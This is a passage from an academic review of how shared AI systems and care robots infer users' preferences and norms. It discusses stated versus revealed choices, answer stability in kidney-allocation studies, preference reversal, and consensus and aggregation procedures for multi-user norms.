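A scale factor can't explain every gap between stated and actual choices, because it moves the predicted percentages towards or away from 50% but never past it. In the experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues, hardly anyone said they would keep money, but everyone did. That change crosses 50%, so one of the other terms must differ.

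The mouse experiment is harder to interpret because more than one explanation fits the result. On the logistic scale, 84% corresponds to a utility difference of 1.66 and 66% to a difference of 0.66, so a scale factor of 0.4 would fully explain the gap. A constant shift towards pressing the button in the real situation would also explain it. Quinlan and Cohen (2025) favour this second kind of explanation in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*. They argue that a response bias (a shift in how readily people choose one option) accounts for the result without any change in moral reasoning.

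One pair of percentages cannot show whether hypothetical answers differ from real choices because they are noisier or because of a constant shift toward one option. If they were merely noisier, people's approval of sacrifice, as measured by the questionnaire, should have predicted the real choice better than the hypothetical one. The estimates went the other way, but the study was too small to rely on this. A better test would vary the number of mice and check whether the gap changes as expected from noise or from a constant shift.

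The method's riskiest assumption is that the survey and residents' actual choices share the same coefficients. Residents who want to seem considerate may exaggerate how much they care about their neighbours' rest but answer honestly about waiting, and then no single scale factor can reconcile the two sets of coefficients. An analyst can check for this by estimating the two equations separately. If the survey coefficients are all about half the size of the choice coefficients, noise is a plausible explanation. If one is half the size and another is double, the survey has measured something other than the preferences behind residents' choices.

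### Whether to follow choices or statements

One argument for trusting choices over stated preferences is that choices have consequences. Ruth has to live with the schedule she picks, but not with an answer she gives on a form. The money experiments and the £11 difference between FeldmanHall's two groups show that this matters. Learning from choices also takes no extra effort from users, and choices reflect details that people forget to mention or can't put into words, such as how loud is too loud.

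But choices reflect the options, information and self-control people had at the time. Twitter's engagement data correctly predicted that people would react to angry political posts, but using it led to a selection of posts they did not prefer. What people say can also show how they will feel about a decision. In the mouse experiment, students who approved more of sacrificing one to save several reported less doubt and discomfort about their decision, even though their approval did not clearly predict which decision they made. A robot that looked only at behaviour would miss that some people were troubled by an action they went along with.

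For preferences about how a group should share things, the economist Charles Manski argues that surveys are the better route. In Manski (2025), *What is the general Welfare?*, he gives a reason why choices may reveal nothing about such preferences. He supposes that a person's utility has the form

*uⱼ* = *fⱼ*[*vⱼ*(*cⱼ*), *P*]

Here *vⱼ*(*cⱼ*) is what person *j* gets out of her own choice *cⱼ*, and *P* describes how choices and opportunities are distributed across the whole population. The function *fⱼ* always rises when *vⱼ* rises, and the population is so large that her choice doesn't change *P*. So even if she cares a great deal about *P*, she does best to choose whatever makes *vⱼ* largest, just as a completely selfish person would.

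Suppose thousands of residents across a chain of homes share a pool of robots, and Ruth believes that everyone should get equal time. An extra half-hour for her makes no noticeable difference to the overall distribution, so she takes it. If she were asked to design the booking system, she would still choose equal shares and accept less time. Anyone who inferred her views from her bookings would get them wrong.

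The argument is weaker when only a few people share a common room. If three people share a robot, Ruth's extra half-hour comes out of Omar's and Lena's time, so we can learn something about her from whether she takes it. Manski also notes that his result conflicts with some real behaviour, such as small donations to large charities. His other argument, that people can choose only among existing options while a researcher can ask about any option, applies to homes of any size. If the home has never had a rota, no record of past behaviour will show who wants one.

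Manski recommends that researchers describe several situations and ask people to predict what they would choose in each. This differs from asking whether something is "fair" without defining the word. Where a description has to leave things out, he has proposed asking for probabilities. For example, Omar might say there is a 70% chance he would accept a rota, because his choice depends on whether he would get the mornings.

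He offers this as the most promising direction for research, but does not show that answers about sharing are accurate. Such answers may be the most open to exaggeration, because people like to be seen as generous. FeldmanHall's readers gave away nearly everything when it cost them nothing. The second study in that paper is somewhat reassuring, because concrete detail brought people's answers close to their behaviour without real money.

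Whether a system follows people's stated preferences or their choices should depend on what it will use them for. Ruth's past requests are a very good guide to which song she will ask for next. But a norm for the common room tells other people what they may do, and residents are entitled to want a rule stricter than their own habits. For norms like this, a considered answer to a concrete question seems the better starting point, and the system can ask again if people's behaviour conflicts with their answers. The system should also consider how much harm a mistake could do. If Lena says that the robot may not share her medical data but often taps "allow" when she is in a hurry, a system that follows her taps may irreversibly reveal private information.

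### When someone else chose the setting

Choices deserve even less weight when someone else arranged the options. *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea, shows that a default can strongly affect choices even when a lot of money is at stake. A large American company began to enrol new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically, though they could leave at any time. Of the employees hired under this rule, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before it. The later hires are very unlikely to have been that much keener on saving.

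The employees could at least change their own enrolment without affecting colleagues. In a shared home, Lena may have to find the tablet, work out the menu and explain herself to Omar. Suppose the system wants to know whether she likes evening music, which is the current setting. It thinks it equally likely that she prefers the setting by 1 unit of utility and that she dislikes it by 1 unit. If changing it takes effort worth *k* units, the chance that she leaves it alone is

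*P*(leave) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*d* + *k*))

where *d* is 1 if she likes the setting and −1 if she doesn't. Bayes' rule then gives the system's new estimate after one evening:

| Effort needed to change the setting | She leaves it alone: chance that she likes it | She changes it: chance that she dislikes it |
|---|---|---|
| None (*k* = 0) | 73% | 73% |
| Considerable (*k* = 2.5) | 54% | 86% |
| Only the manager can change it | 50% | Cannot happen |

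If changing the setting takes considerable effort, the system learns almost nothing when she leaves it alone, because she would do so 82% of the time even if she disliked it. If only the manager can change it, the system learns nothing from her inaction. If she makes the change despite the effort, that is stronger evidence of her preference than it would be if changing were easy. A system would therefore be wrong to count every evening without a complaint as a vote for the current norm.

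Watching for longer may not help. If Lena decided independently each night, ten quiet evenings would raise the 54% to about 85%. But if she stays silent every night because Omar once snapped at her, the evenings after the first add no information.

Other residents also influence people's choices. Ruth may switch the music off whenever Omar comes in because she knows he hates it. She may prefer a norm against playing music when someone present dislikes it, or she may only want to avoid an argument. If the system records her choice as a dislike of music and later combines everyone's preferences, Omar's wish counts twice, once as his own and once as hers.

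Choices made out of fairness can also mislead an observer. When participants in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* faced the same choice a second time, about a third switched, mainly to spread the harm evenly. Suppose Ruth wants to take turns with Omar, so she asks for music on Monday and the silence he prefers on Tuesday. A system that averages her choices will wrongly conclude that she doesn't care either way.

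A system could reduce these errors by recording who chose each setting, who can change it and who was in the room. If the residents agree, it could also try a different default for a week and see whether anyone changes it back. Choices that affect nobody else, such as what Lena plays in her own room, are better evidence of her taste, but not of what she thinks suits the common room. If the system's only evidence is a setting that Lena never touched, it should leave a 0 in her profile and ask her.

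## How far answers depend on the day and on the question

Asking Lena only helps if she would give much the same answer next week. Surveys that supply preferences to AI systems usually ask each person each question once, so they cannot show whether people's answers are stable. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants some questions repeatedly over two weeks.

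### Ten sessions of kidney decisions

Participants decided which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Each of the ten sessions contained 60 pairs of patients. Most pairs were random, but six appeared in every session, and in the second of the two studies they appeared twice per session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their features to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise.

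The researchers recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but analysed only those who answered at least half the questions, 19 in the first and 52 in the second. For each repeated pair of patients, they measured a person's stability as the share of her answers that matched her more frequent choice. Someone who chose the same patient eight times out of ten was 80% stable.

When nearly everyone agreed on the better candidate, people made their usual choice about 99% of the time. In the second study, three pairs divided the participants, who departed from their usual choice on these pairs 12–14% of the time. In one of them, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependant. Patient B would gain 20 years, had waited three and had no dependants. Only one pair in the first study divided people as much, and they departed from their usual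 choice on it 10% of the time. (The abstract gives a range of 10–18%, but the highest average in the results is about 14%.) Only 5 of the 52 participants in the second study never changed an answer to any repeated pair.

This measure makes people look steadier than they are. Someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average, because one side usually comes up more often. A person who departs from her usual choice 14% of the time will give different answers on two randomly chosen days 24% of the time.

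The score also doesn't depend on the order of the answers. Someone who answers "yes, yes, yes, no, no, no" has probably changed her mind, while someone who answers "yes, no, no, yes, no, yes" may never have had a settled view, but both count as 50% stable.

### A model trained on one session

Boerstler and colleagues also trained separate statistical models on each session's answers. They had the models predict the participant's choice for every possible pair of patients, and counted how often two models agreed. These are the averages from the second study:

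| Models compared | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Same participant, different sessions | 80% | 83% |
| A fixed rule, different sessions | 89% | 89% |
| Different participants, all their sessions | 73% | 78% |

The middle row is a control in which a computer answered the same questions using a fixed rule. Models trained on its different sessions still disagreed 11% of the time, because 60 answers are too few to learn even a fixed rule exactly. If people's rules are about as easy to learn as the computer's, changes in their answers account for only 7 to 9 of the 17 to 20 percentage points of disagreement in the top row.

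The researchers were surprised that two models of the same person agreed only slightly more often than models of two different people. The comparison is not quite fair, because the models of different people learned from all of each person's sessions, up to 600 answers, while the models of the same person learned from one session each. A person's answers are probably more consistent than the table suggests.

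*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger version with up to five sessions, about two days apart. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Those 404 changed their answers 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the pair.

Simple models' error rates were up to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable ones, as expected, since erratic answers are hard to predict. In three of four tests, errors for the least stable group also grew as more questions separated the prediction from the training data. Pure noise would have kept the error rate level, so these participants' way of deciding seems to have drifted.

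Participants with stable answers also changed, relying increasingly over the sessions on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they thought, or they may have grown tired from reading about kidney patients. A designer would want to keep the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but Keswani and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to tell the two apart from choices alone.

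### Modelling assumptions that failed

Many models of moral preferences give each feature a fixed weight and add up the results. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States about kidney allocation to see whether people reason that way.

Half of the participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules, so the assumption of additivity failed. One of them considered only whether a patient had any dependants, because she thought the suffering would be enormous whether one child lost a parent or two did. A fixed weight per dependant would count the second child as much as the first. The assumption that weights are independent also failed, because another participant gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar.

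Four people also changed their opinions partway through a conversation, including one who had said that working hours shouldn't matter and then used them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their decisions. Many said that weighing features described their approach well, but they could only say which features mattered more, not by how much.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, responded with a model in two stages. It first transforms each feature with a rule learned from the person's choices, then combines the results. If the second stage uses the Bradley–Terry model, a simple version is

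*P*(*A* over *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^−Σᵢ[*hᵢ*(*aᵢ*) − *hᵢ*(*bᵢ*)])

Here *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the two options' values on feature *i*, and *hᵢ* is the person's rule for that feature. If *hᵢ* multiplies by a constant, this is the ordinary weighted sum. But *hᵢ* can also be a threshold. If Omar objects to music when there are visitors, however many, then *hᵢ* is 0 for no visitors and 1 for one or more.

Cousins and colleagues report that such models predict kidney-allocation choices at least as well as earlier models. Since the earlier models sometimes do equally well, a model can evidently misdescribe how people reason and still predict their choices well. A stronger argument for thresholds than predictive accuracy is that Omar can check them. He can confirm that he minds visitors hearing the music, but would struggle to confirm a weight of 0.37.

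Methods that choose each question based on earlier answers can also fail when their assumptions don't hold. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested two such methods on simulated people whose preferences changed partway through. With five features, the better method recovered and overtook random questioning within about 20 questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both methods often did no better than random questioning, or even worse, because they kept building on outdated answers. They also lost most of their advantage when the weights given to the features fluctuated from one question to the next. One remedy the paper suggests is to give recent answers more weight, which makes sense if someone's preferences have really changed, but not if they were just tired when they answered.

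### Preference reversal and constructed preferences

The repeated kidney questions always had the same form. Changing a question's form can shift answers in a predictable direction, as the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets with almost the same expected value. In one pair, the first bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the second gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

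Many people chose the safer of two bets, but when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each one, they often named a higher price for the riskier bet. This is called preference reversal. In the first experiment, 73% of participants reversed in this way every time they had chosen the safer bet.

Random mistakes would produce reversals in both directions, but the opposite reversal was much rarer. A common explanation is that people start from the dollar amounts when they set a price but pay more attention to the chance of winning when they choose.

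Something similar could happen with norms. Suppose one norm guarantees Ruth half an hour of quiet every day, and another gives her three hours but only on days without visitors. She might choose the first. But if the robot asks how many minutes she would wait for help in exchange for each, she may give a larger number for the second because it mentions three hours. A robot that uses only one format will then record a clear preference, with no sign that the other format would have reversed it.

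Results like these led to the thesis, set out in Slovic's 1995 article "The construction of preference", that people often construct preferences when asked for them. On this view, Ruth may have had no preference between the two norms until the robot asked, and the format helped create one. Her firm likes and dislikes can still limit what she constructs, so if she can't bear brass bands, no wording will make her want one at breakfast.

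### Whether strong preferences are more stable

One could object that only weak preferences shift. Lichtenstein and Slovic deliberately made their bets nearly equal, whereas people would choose $400 over $4 however the question was asked.

The kidney data mostly support this reply. Answers on clear cases were almost perfectly stable. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how highly each participant scored the two patients in a pair. On the pairs that divided people, participants with a larger gap between the scores changed their answers less. The correlation between gap and stability was 0.43, so the gap accounts for only about 18% of the variation.

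Haste does not seem to explain the unstable answers. Answers that took at least nine seconds were no more stable than the rest, and people spent longer on answers that departed from their usual choice. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain much either, since the patients in one of the clear cases differed on all five features.

However, the test is partly circular. In a Bradley–Terry model, a strong preference is by definition one that produces the same choice nearly every time. In the second study, a fifth of the answers used to estimate the scores also came from the repeated pairs, so participants who changed their answers on those pairs would tend to show a smaller gap between scores. The 2025 follow-up avoided this second problem by estimating the scores from only the other pairs, and still found that answers were less stable when the scores were closer. A more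 independent test would be to ask people how sure they are of each answer and check whether they repeat the confident ones.

Even if the reply is right, the difficulty remains. As Boerstler and colleagues point out, close cases are the most informative about where a person draws the line, and answers change most on these cases. How often answers change may also be different in a nursing home. Residents know far more about their own evenings than laypeople know about allocating kidneys, but they may have no settled views about a robot that arrived last month.

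### Forced choices and "it depends"

Participants in the kidney study had to pick a patient even if they had no preference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when respondents don't have to pick. It tested 24 language models, not people, so the results apply directly only to models, including those that designers use as stand-ins for users.

Each model compared 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, two at a time, which gave a ranking of its stated preferences. It then chose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas, which gave a second ranking. The researchers used Spearman's correlation to measure how well the two rankings matched, where 1 means identical, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite. They varied whether the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends".

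| Extra answers allowed in | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| Neither task | Varied widely, about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| The value comparisons only | Higher across models, about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Both tasks | Near zero or negative for many models |

Forced answers to the value comparisons seem to have been very noisy. When the models could decline to choose, they did so in 48% to 100% of the comparisons, and the remaining answers better matched their choices in the dilemmas.

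The sharp drop in correlation in the last row does not show that models act against their stated values. The researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings, and many models gave so many neutral answers to the dilemmas that little remained to rank. The low correlation may only mean that these models rarely took a side.

A designer who asks a language model to play Omar and choose between quiet and company will get one or the other every time. But the model might answer "depends" to most of these questions if that were an option, in which case the designer would be building the robot around preferences that came from forcing a choice.

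Whether people respond in the same way is an open question. Researchers could test it by offering the extra answers to half of a group and requiring the other half to choose, then comparing how well each half's definite answers predict what its members say and choose a week later. Several participants in the kidney interviews wanted more information before committing themselves, which gives some reason to expect that the extra answers would help.

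### Asking again and recording doubt

Repeating a question even once helps. Suppose Lena gives her usual answer 86% of the time, and the robot has no idea beforehand what that answer is. After one yes, the chance that she usually says yes is 86%. If she says yes again a few days later, it rises to 97%. About a quarter of the time, her second answer will differ from her first, and the robot will learn that she isn't settled on that question.

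This calculation assumes that the two answers are independent. If the robot asks twice in one afternoon, Lena may repeat her first answer from memory or answer both times in the same mood, so the robot should wait a few days and change the order of the options. Boerstler and colleagues consider a single survey adequate when preferences are clear or 80–90% stability is good enough, and recommend repeating difficult questions with serious consequences. In the home, the robot would therefore repeat a question about sharing medical data but not one about the choice of a waltz.

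The answers also need more room than a 1, a −1 or a 0 in Lena's profile:

| What Lena has said about afternoon music | What to record | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Unknown | Ask her |
| "Either is fine" | No preference | Stop asking |
| "It depends" | Depends | Ask what it depends on, and split the context |
| Yes on Monday, no on Thursday | Both answers, with dates | Ask what changed |

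The answer "it depends" is useful only if the robot asks what it depends on. If Lena replies that it depends on whether anyone is on the phone, the robot learns about a context it lacked. Without the follow-up, some people might say "it depends" just to end the questioning, and the robot would have no norm to follow. The record should also include each question's format, in case two answers differ because one was a choice and the other a rating.

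Finally, Lena should be able to see and change the norms stored in her name. When she changes one, the robot can ask whether the change applies only today or from now on. If it shows her an earlier answer before she gives a new one, she may stick to the earlier answer just to seem consistent. It would do better to take her new answer first, then point out any difference and let her decide which answer stands.

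## Finding norms that every user accepts

Once a shared system has a profile for each user, it can look for norms that all of them accept. Serramia and colleagues describe a procedure for this in *Multi-user Norm Consensus*. In their example, Anna, Ben and Claire are about to use a company meeting room that has a smart assistant. Anna is happy for it to share files but not voice recordings, which are a kind of file. Ben is happy for it to share files, and Claire is happy for it to share data if it notifies people. The assistant knows nothing else about their preferences.

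### When users count as agreeing

An action can have one of four statuses in a context:

| Status | Condition | Example in the meeting room |
|---|---|---|
| Non-consensus | Someone approves in this context or a more general one, and someone disapproves in this context or a more specific one | Sharing files |
| Positive consensus | There is no such conflict, and every user approves in this context or a more general one | Sharing files other than voice recordings, with notification |
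| Negative consensus | There is no such conflict, and every user disapproves in this context or a more general one | None |
| Unknown | Anything else | Sharing with notification (the assistant has only Claire's view) |

Users can agree without mentioning the same context. For example, if Ben approves of sharing files and Claire approves of sharing with notification, both approve of sharing files with notification.

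Serramia and colleagues require the resulting norms to have three properties. Preference alignment means every permission comes from a positive consensus and every prohibition from a negative one. Maximal regulation means the norms cover every context in which the users have a consensus. Minimality means no smaller set of norms would cover the same situations, so it favours general norms.

As the Sunday music example showed, the definition overlooks objections broader than the context in question. If the assistant applied it to the raw answers, sharing voice recordings with notification would count as a positive consensus, because Anna approved of sharing files and objected only to voice recordings in general. The assistant therefore has to work out what Anna's general approval covers before it looks for a consensus.

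### Building the preference graph

People often state a general rule and then an exception that contradicts it. Someone who says "You can tell my family, but not my father" has both approved and disapproved of telling their father, since he is part of the family. The procedure resolves such contradictions with a preference graph, which has a node for each context someone has mentioned and arrows that connect specific contexts to more general ones. Each node lists the users who approve and those who disapprove.

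The next step, propagation, extends general preferences to more specific contexts. It also adds a node for "files except voice recordings", the part of "files" that no other node covers. Ben's approval of files now applies to voice recordings and to all other files. Anna's approval applies only to the other files, because a general answer never overrides a specific one from the same person.

The last step is cancellation. Anna objects to one kind of file, so the assistant removes her approval from the general node.

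| Context | Raw answers | After propagation | After cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Anna and Ben approve | Anna and Ben approve | Ben approves |
| Voice recordings | Anna disapproves | Ben approves, Anna disapproves | Ben approves, Anna disapproves |
| Files except voice recordings | Not in the graph | Anna and Ben approve | Anna and Ben approve |
| Notification | Claire approves | Claire approves | Claire approves |

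### Choosing contexts that cover everyone

A context is a candidate for a permission if at least one user approves of the action there and nobody disapproves. That leaves files, files except voice recordings, and notification. Voice recordings drop out because Anna objects. (The paper's example keeps a variable for them, contrary to its own definition, but this doesn't affect the result.)

The assistant then needs a combination of candidates in which every user approves of at least one. This is a version of the set-cover problem. Each context covers the users who approve of it, and the goal is to cover everybody with as few contexts as possible. As in value-aligned norm selection, a solver sets a variable *xᵢ* to 1 for each candidate *i* that it chooses and to 0 for the rest. It minimises

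Σᵢ (*gᵢ* + 1) × *xᵢ*

where *gᵢ* is the number of candidates more general than *i*. Specific contexts therefore cost more than general ones. The solution has to satisfy two kinds of constraint:

Σ *xᵢ* ≥ 1 for every user, summed over the contexts that user approves of

*xᵢ* + *xⱼ* ≤ 1 whenever *i* is more general than *j*

The second constraint prevents the solver from choosing "files" together with "files except voice recordings".

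In the meeting room, let *f* stand for files, *e* for files except voice recordings, and *n* for notification. The solver minimises *f* + 2*e* + *n* subject to

- *e* ≥ 1 (Anna)
- *f* + *e* ≥ 1 (Ben)
- *n* ≥ 1 (Claire)
- *f* + *e* ≤ 1 (no overlap)

The only solution is *e* = 1, *n* = 1 and *f* = 0. This gives the norm "if the data are files other than voice recordings and the assistant notifies the users, sharing is permitted".

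There may be other consensuses, so the solver runs again. For each combination *S* that it has already found, it adds the constraint

Σᵢ min(*xᵢ* + Σⱼ *xⱼ*, 1) < |*S*|

Here *i* ranges over the contexts in *S*, and *j* over the candidates more specific than *i*. This constraint rules out the same combination and any narrower version of it. In the example, it becomes *e* + *n* < 2, which is incompatible with the constraints for Anna and Claire, so the search ends. The search for prohibitions swaps approval and disapproval. It finds none because Anna has the only objection, and Ben approves of the sharing she objects to.

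Serramia and colleagues offer a proof that this procedure always produces the smallest set of norms, but the weights can lead the solver to choose a narrow norm first and a broader one later. Suppose Claire approves of sharing files and, separately, work files. Anna approves of work photos and client portraits, and Ben approves of client files. Work photos and client files each have two more general candidates, so their weights add up to 6. Client portraits have four, so their weight is only 5, and they cover all three users on their own. The solver therefore permits sharing client portraits. On its next run, it permits sharing any work photo that is also a client file, which makes the norm about portraits redundant. The redundancy doesn't harm users, and a final check that deletes redundant norms would fix it.

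### Running time

To test the procedure's speed, Serramia and colleagues generated 4,200 preference graphs, each with 100 contexts and five simulated users. They varied the share of preferences that the system knew and the number of links between contexts. On a 2018 laptop, the procedure found 179,296 consensuses, taking 0.038 seconds each on average and never more than 0.9 seconds.

The slowest problem had 7,612 consensuses, which would take nearly five minutes to find at the average speed. That is too slow for the proposed use, in which people's phones send their preferences to a device as they walk up to it. Serramia and colleagues argue that no real setting would produce so many. This seems right, because the slow problems had almost no links between contexts, while real contexts such as files and voice recordings are often related. But even the average of 43 consensuses per graph is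 more than most people would want to read before a meeting, although extreme cases probably account for much of that average.

### Cases without a norm

The procedure creates no norm for voice recordings because Anna and Ben disagree about them. Whether the assistant may share them depends on its default, which the paper does not specify. If it may do anything that no norm prohibits, it can share the recordings despite Anna's objection, and the permission to share other files is redundant. If it may do only what a norm permits, it cannot share the recordings, which is the outcome Anna wants.

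Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) make this choice explicit in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*. They consider it more reasonable to prohibit sensitive actions, such as sharing personal information, by default and to permit simple ones, such as walking. That works well for the meeting room, but neither default is neutral for music in a common room. Omar wins his dispute with Ruth about the evening if the robot plays music only when a norm permits it, and Ruth wins if the robot plays music unless a norm prohibits it.

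There is also no norm for cases in which the assistant doesn't know someone's view, but asking that person might help, as with Lena and afternoon music. If Claire said that the assistant could share files without notifying her, the norm would cover all files except voice recordings, with or without notification. Serramia and colleagues leave the choice of questions to future work.

Because a single objection can block a norm, consensus becomes rare in large groups. Suppose each resident of a nursing home has a 90% chance of accepting a norm, independently of the others. The chance that everyone accepts it is 59% with five residents, but only 1.5% with forty. Residents' views are probably more similar than they would be if they were independent, but the home would still need another way to settle most disagreements.

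The result also depends on who counts as a user. If Anna leaves the meeting early, the procedure runs again for just Ben and Claire and permits sharing any file with notification, including recordings of what Anna said. For personal data, the assistant should therefore count everyone whose data it holds as a user, even after they leave.

### Objections the procedure misses

Unanimity should at least guarantee that no norm overrides a stated objection. The procedure can fail to do this when two contexts overlap but neither is more general than the other.

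Suppose Ruth, Omar and Lena all approve of music in the afternoon, but Lena objects to music when visitors are present. "Afternoon" and "visitors present" are separate nodes with no arrow between them. The procedure permits afternoon music because everyone approves of it and nobody has objected to it in general. The robot may therefore play music on an afternoon with visitors, despite Lena's objection.

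Serramia and colleagues intend to leave a preference unspecified when a context falls under both an approval and a disapproval. But their graph includes only contexts that somebody has mentioned, and nobody has mentioned afternoons with visitors. Olson and colleagues instead apply the prohibition wherever one person's permission and prohibition overlap, regardless of which came first. Under this rule, the home would permit music only on afternoons without visitors, at least until someone asked Lena what she wanted.

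Olson and colleagues also account for the order in which people say things, which a preference profile doesn't record. In one example, Karli tells an assistant that it must share her health conditions with her children. Later she says, "Do not share my medical records." Under their rules, the later prohibition cancels the earlier instruction. Under the preference graph, the children would be an exception whichever statement came last, so the assistant would keep sharing with them. If Karli meant to stop all sharing, that would be a serious mistake. Their program correctly answered all 1,536 queries in a set of synthetic dialogues, but its rules deal with one person's norms at a time. A shared system could use these rules to update each person's profile before comparing profiles.

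Another weakness is that the procedure infers people's views of specific cases from their general answers. Claire approved of sharing with notification but never mentioned files, and she may have been thinking of calendar entries. Olson and colleagues call this kind of inference "an estimation" because the person may have left an exception unstated.

Evidence is mixed on how safe such estimates are. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that the recipient, the purpose and the type of content had no significant effect on people's privacy expectations for chatbot data. It concludes that people care more about procedural safeguards than about who receives the data. Claire's answer fits this conclusion, since notification is a procedural safeguard. But in Abdi and colleagues' survey of voice assistants, the recipient mattered most. A factor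 that has no effect on average may still matter a great deal to Claire. Before sharing something sensitive, the assistant should show her the norm it has inferred, with an example she didn't mention.

### Requiring agreement from fewer users

For large groups, Serramia and colleagues suggest requiring agreement from only a threshold number of users, *θ*. One constraint then replaces the separate ones for each user:

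Σᵤ min(Σᵢ *xᵢ*, 1) ≥ *θ*

The inner sum runs over the contexts that user *u* approves of, and the minimum counts each user only once. The paper describes the requirement as "at least" *θ* users but prints the formula with > instead of ≥, so a designer who copied the formula would require one more user than intended.

If two of the three colleagues are enough, the solver finds two norms:

| Norm | Users it counts as agreeing | What changes |
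|---|---|---|
| Sharing files other than voice recordings is permitted | Anna and Ben | The assistant no longer has to notify anyone |
| Sharing files is permitted if the assistant notifies the users | Ben and Claire | The assistant may share voice recordings |

Permitting voice recordings overrides Anna's explicit objection. A majority rule might reasonably do that, but the procedure does it without counting her objection. Cancellation removed her approval of files in general but left no objection in its place, so the solver treats her as having no view.

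The procedure doesn't apply the threshold consistently either. In the nursing home, Omar and Lena object to evening music, while Ruth approves of music at any time. Even with a threshold of two, the procedure doesn't prohibit evening music, because a context is a candidate for a prohibition only if nobody approves of the action there. Ruth's one vote therefore blocks the norm, although Anna's objection couldn't block the sharing of voice recordings. To apply the threshold consistently, a designer would also have to change the rule for selecting candidates.

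Neither version takes account of how strongly people feel. Anna's objection counts as −1 whether she fears a leak or just dislikes the sound of her voice. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) proposes unanimity weighted by people's stakes in a decision, and explicitly labels any lower threshold a relaxation of that principle. The weights would make a difference here only with a lower threshold, because strict unanimity requires everyone with a stake to agree, whatever their weight.

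Suppose Anna's stake is 0.5 because the recordings are of her, and Ben and Claire have stakes of 0.25 each. If a norm passes only when its supporters' stakes total at least 0.7, the norm that Anna and Ben support passes with 0.75, and the norm that would release voice recordings, which only Ben and Claire support, fails with 0.5. This protects Anna, but somebody has to set the stakes, and if users set their own, each has a reason to exaggerate.

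### Extensions and tests since 2024

George and Ozaki (2025) use a looser idea of agreement in *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*. They look for statements that follow from at least one person's views and contradict no single statement by anyone else. In their example, one person would rather save one adult and four children from a car accident than two adults, three children and three dogs, and another has the opposite preference. A possible middle ground is that saving one adult and four children is at least as good as saving two adults and three children without any dogs.

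A middle ground doesn't need everyone's approval. If Ruth asks for afternoon music and nobody's statements conflict with that, it can be part of the middle ground even if Lena has never been asked. This makes agreement easier to find, but it assumes that users who haven't answered don't object. George and Ozaki prove that there may be no middle ground or more than one, and they note that a middle ground may not be enough to make a decision.

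*Disagree and Commit* (Kampik and Nieves, 2025) measures how close a group is to agreement. In its example, three managers consider initiatives *a*, *b* and *c*. The first wants all three, the second wants only *b* and *c*, and the third wants none. Choosing *b* and *c* matches the first manager's wishes on two initiatives, the second's on all three and the third's on one, so the average satisfaction is two-thirds and the lowest is one-third. A robot could use such scores to decide whether to keep looking for a consensus. It should check the lowest score as well as the average, because the average can be high even when one resident is very unhappy.

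A system can also go back to its users when they disagree. The consensus facilitator in *Cyber-human social co-operating system* (2025) analyses participants' preferences and presents proposals they might accept. If they don't agree, it changes the options and asks for their preferences again. In *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), a robot instead weighs users' arguments when a caregiver and the person she cares for want different things.

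None of these studies tests whether people accept consensus norms. In the user study for *MAP* (2025), a language-model system for resolving conflicts between users, participants said that resolving such conflicts themselves was mentally and emotionally draining. For high-stakes tasks, they wanted the system to suggest solutions that people could confirm or adjust. One participant said that initial preferences "are never set in stone". This suggests that users should be able to reopen a consensus norm, but the study did not test Serramia and colleagues' procedure. *Alexa, Do Not Say That in Front of my Boss!* (Warin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 944 people in Germany and Singapore about smart speakers in different social contexts. Their answers could provide realistic preferences for a test of consensus norms.

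Researchers could run a first test without recruiting anyone by using the survey by Abdi and colleagues, in which each person judged many specific situations. They could form random groups of five from people who judged the same situations, give the procedure some of their answers, and count how often the resulting norms conflict with the remaining answers. This would show how often people who approve of a norm in general object to it in a specific situation. It would not show whether five people who actually share a speaker would accept the norms, since their objections might depend on their relationships with each other.

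## Combining conflicting preferences by a fixed rule

A search for unanimous norms finds nothing when residents flatly disagree, which is when the robot most needs an answer. An aggregation rule is meant to provide one even then. Averaging the residents' preferences is the obvious choice, but different kinds of average favour different people.

### Minimising the distance to everyone

Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, look for the value system that lies closest to everybody's. They measure a candidate's distance from the group by

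*Uₚ* = (Σᵢ Σⱼ *wᵢ* × |*Rᵢ*[*j*] − *S*[*j*]|ᵖ)^(1/*p*)

Here *Rᵢ*[*j*] is the weight or rank that person *i* gives to value *j*, *S*[*j*] is the candidate's weight or rank for that value, and *wᵢ* is how much person *i* counts. The exponent *p* sets how much large disagreements matter. A gap of 0.8 counts as much as four gaps of 0.2 when *p* is 1, and as much as sixteen when *p* is 2. As *p* grows towards infinity, only the largest gap matters.

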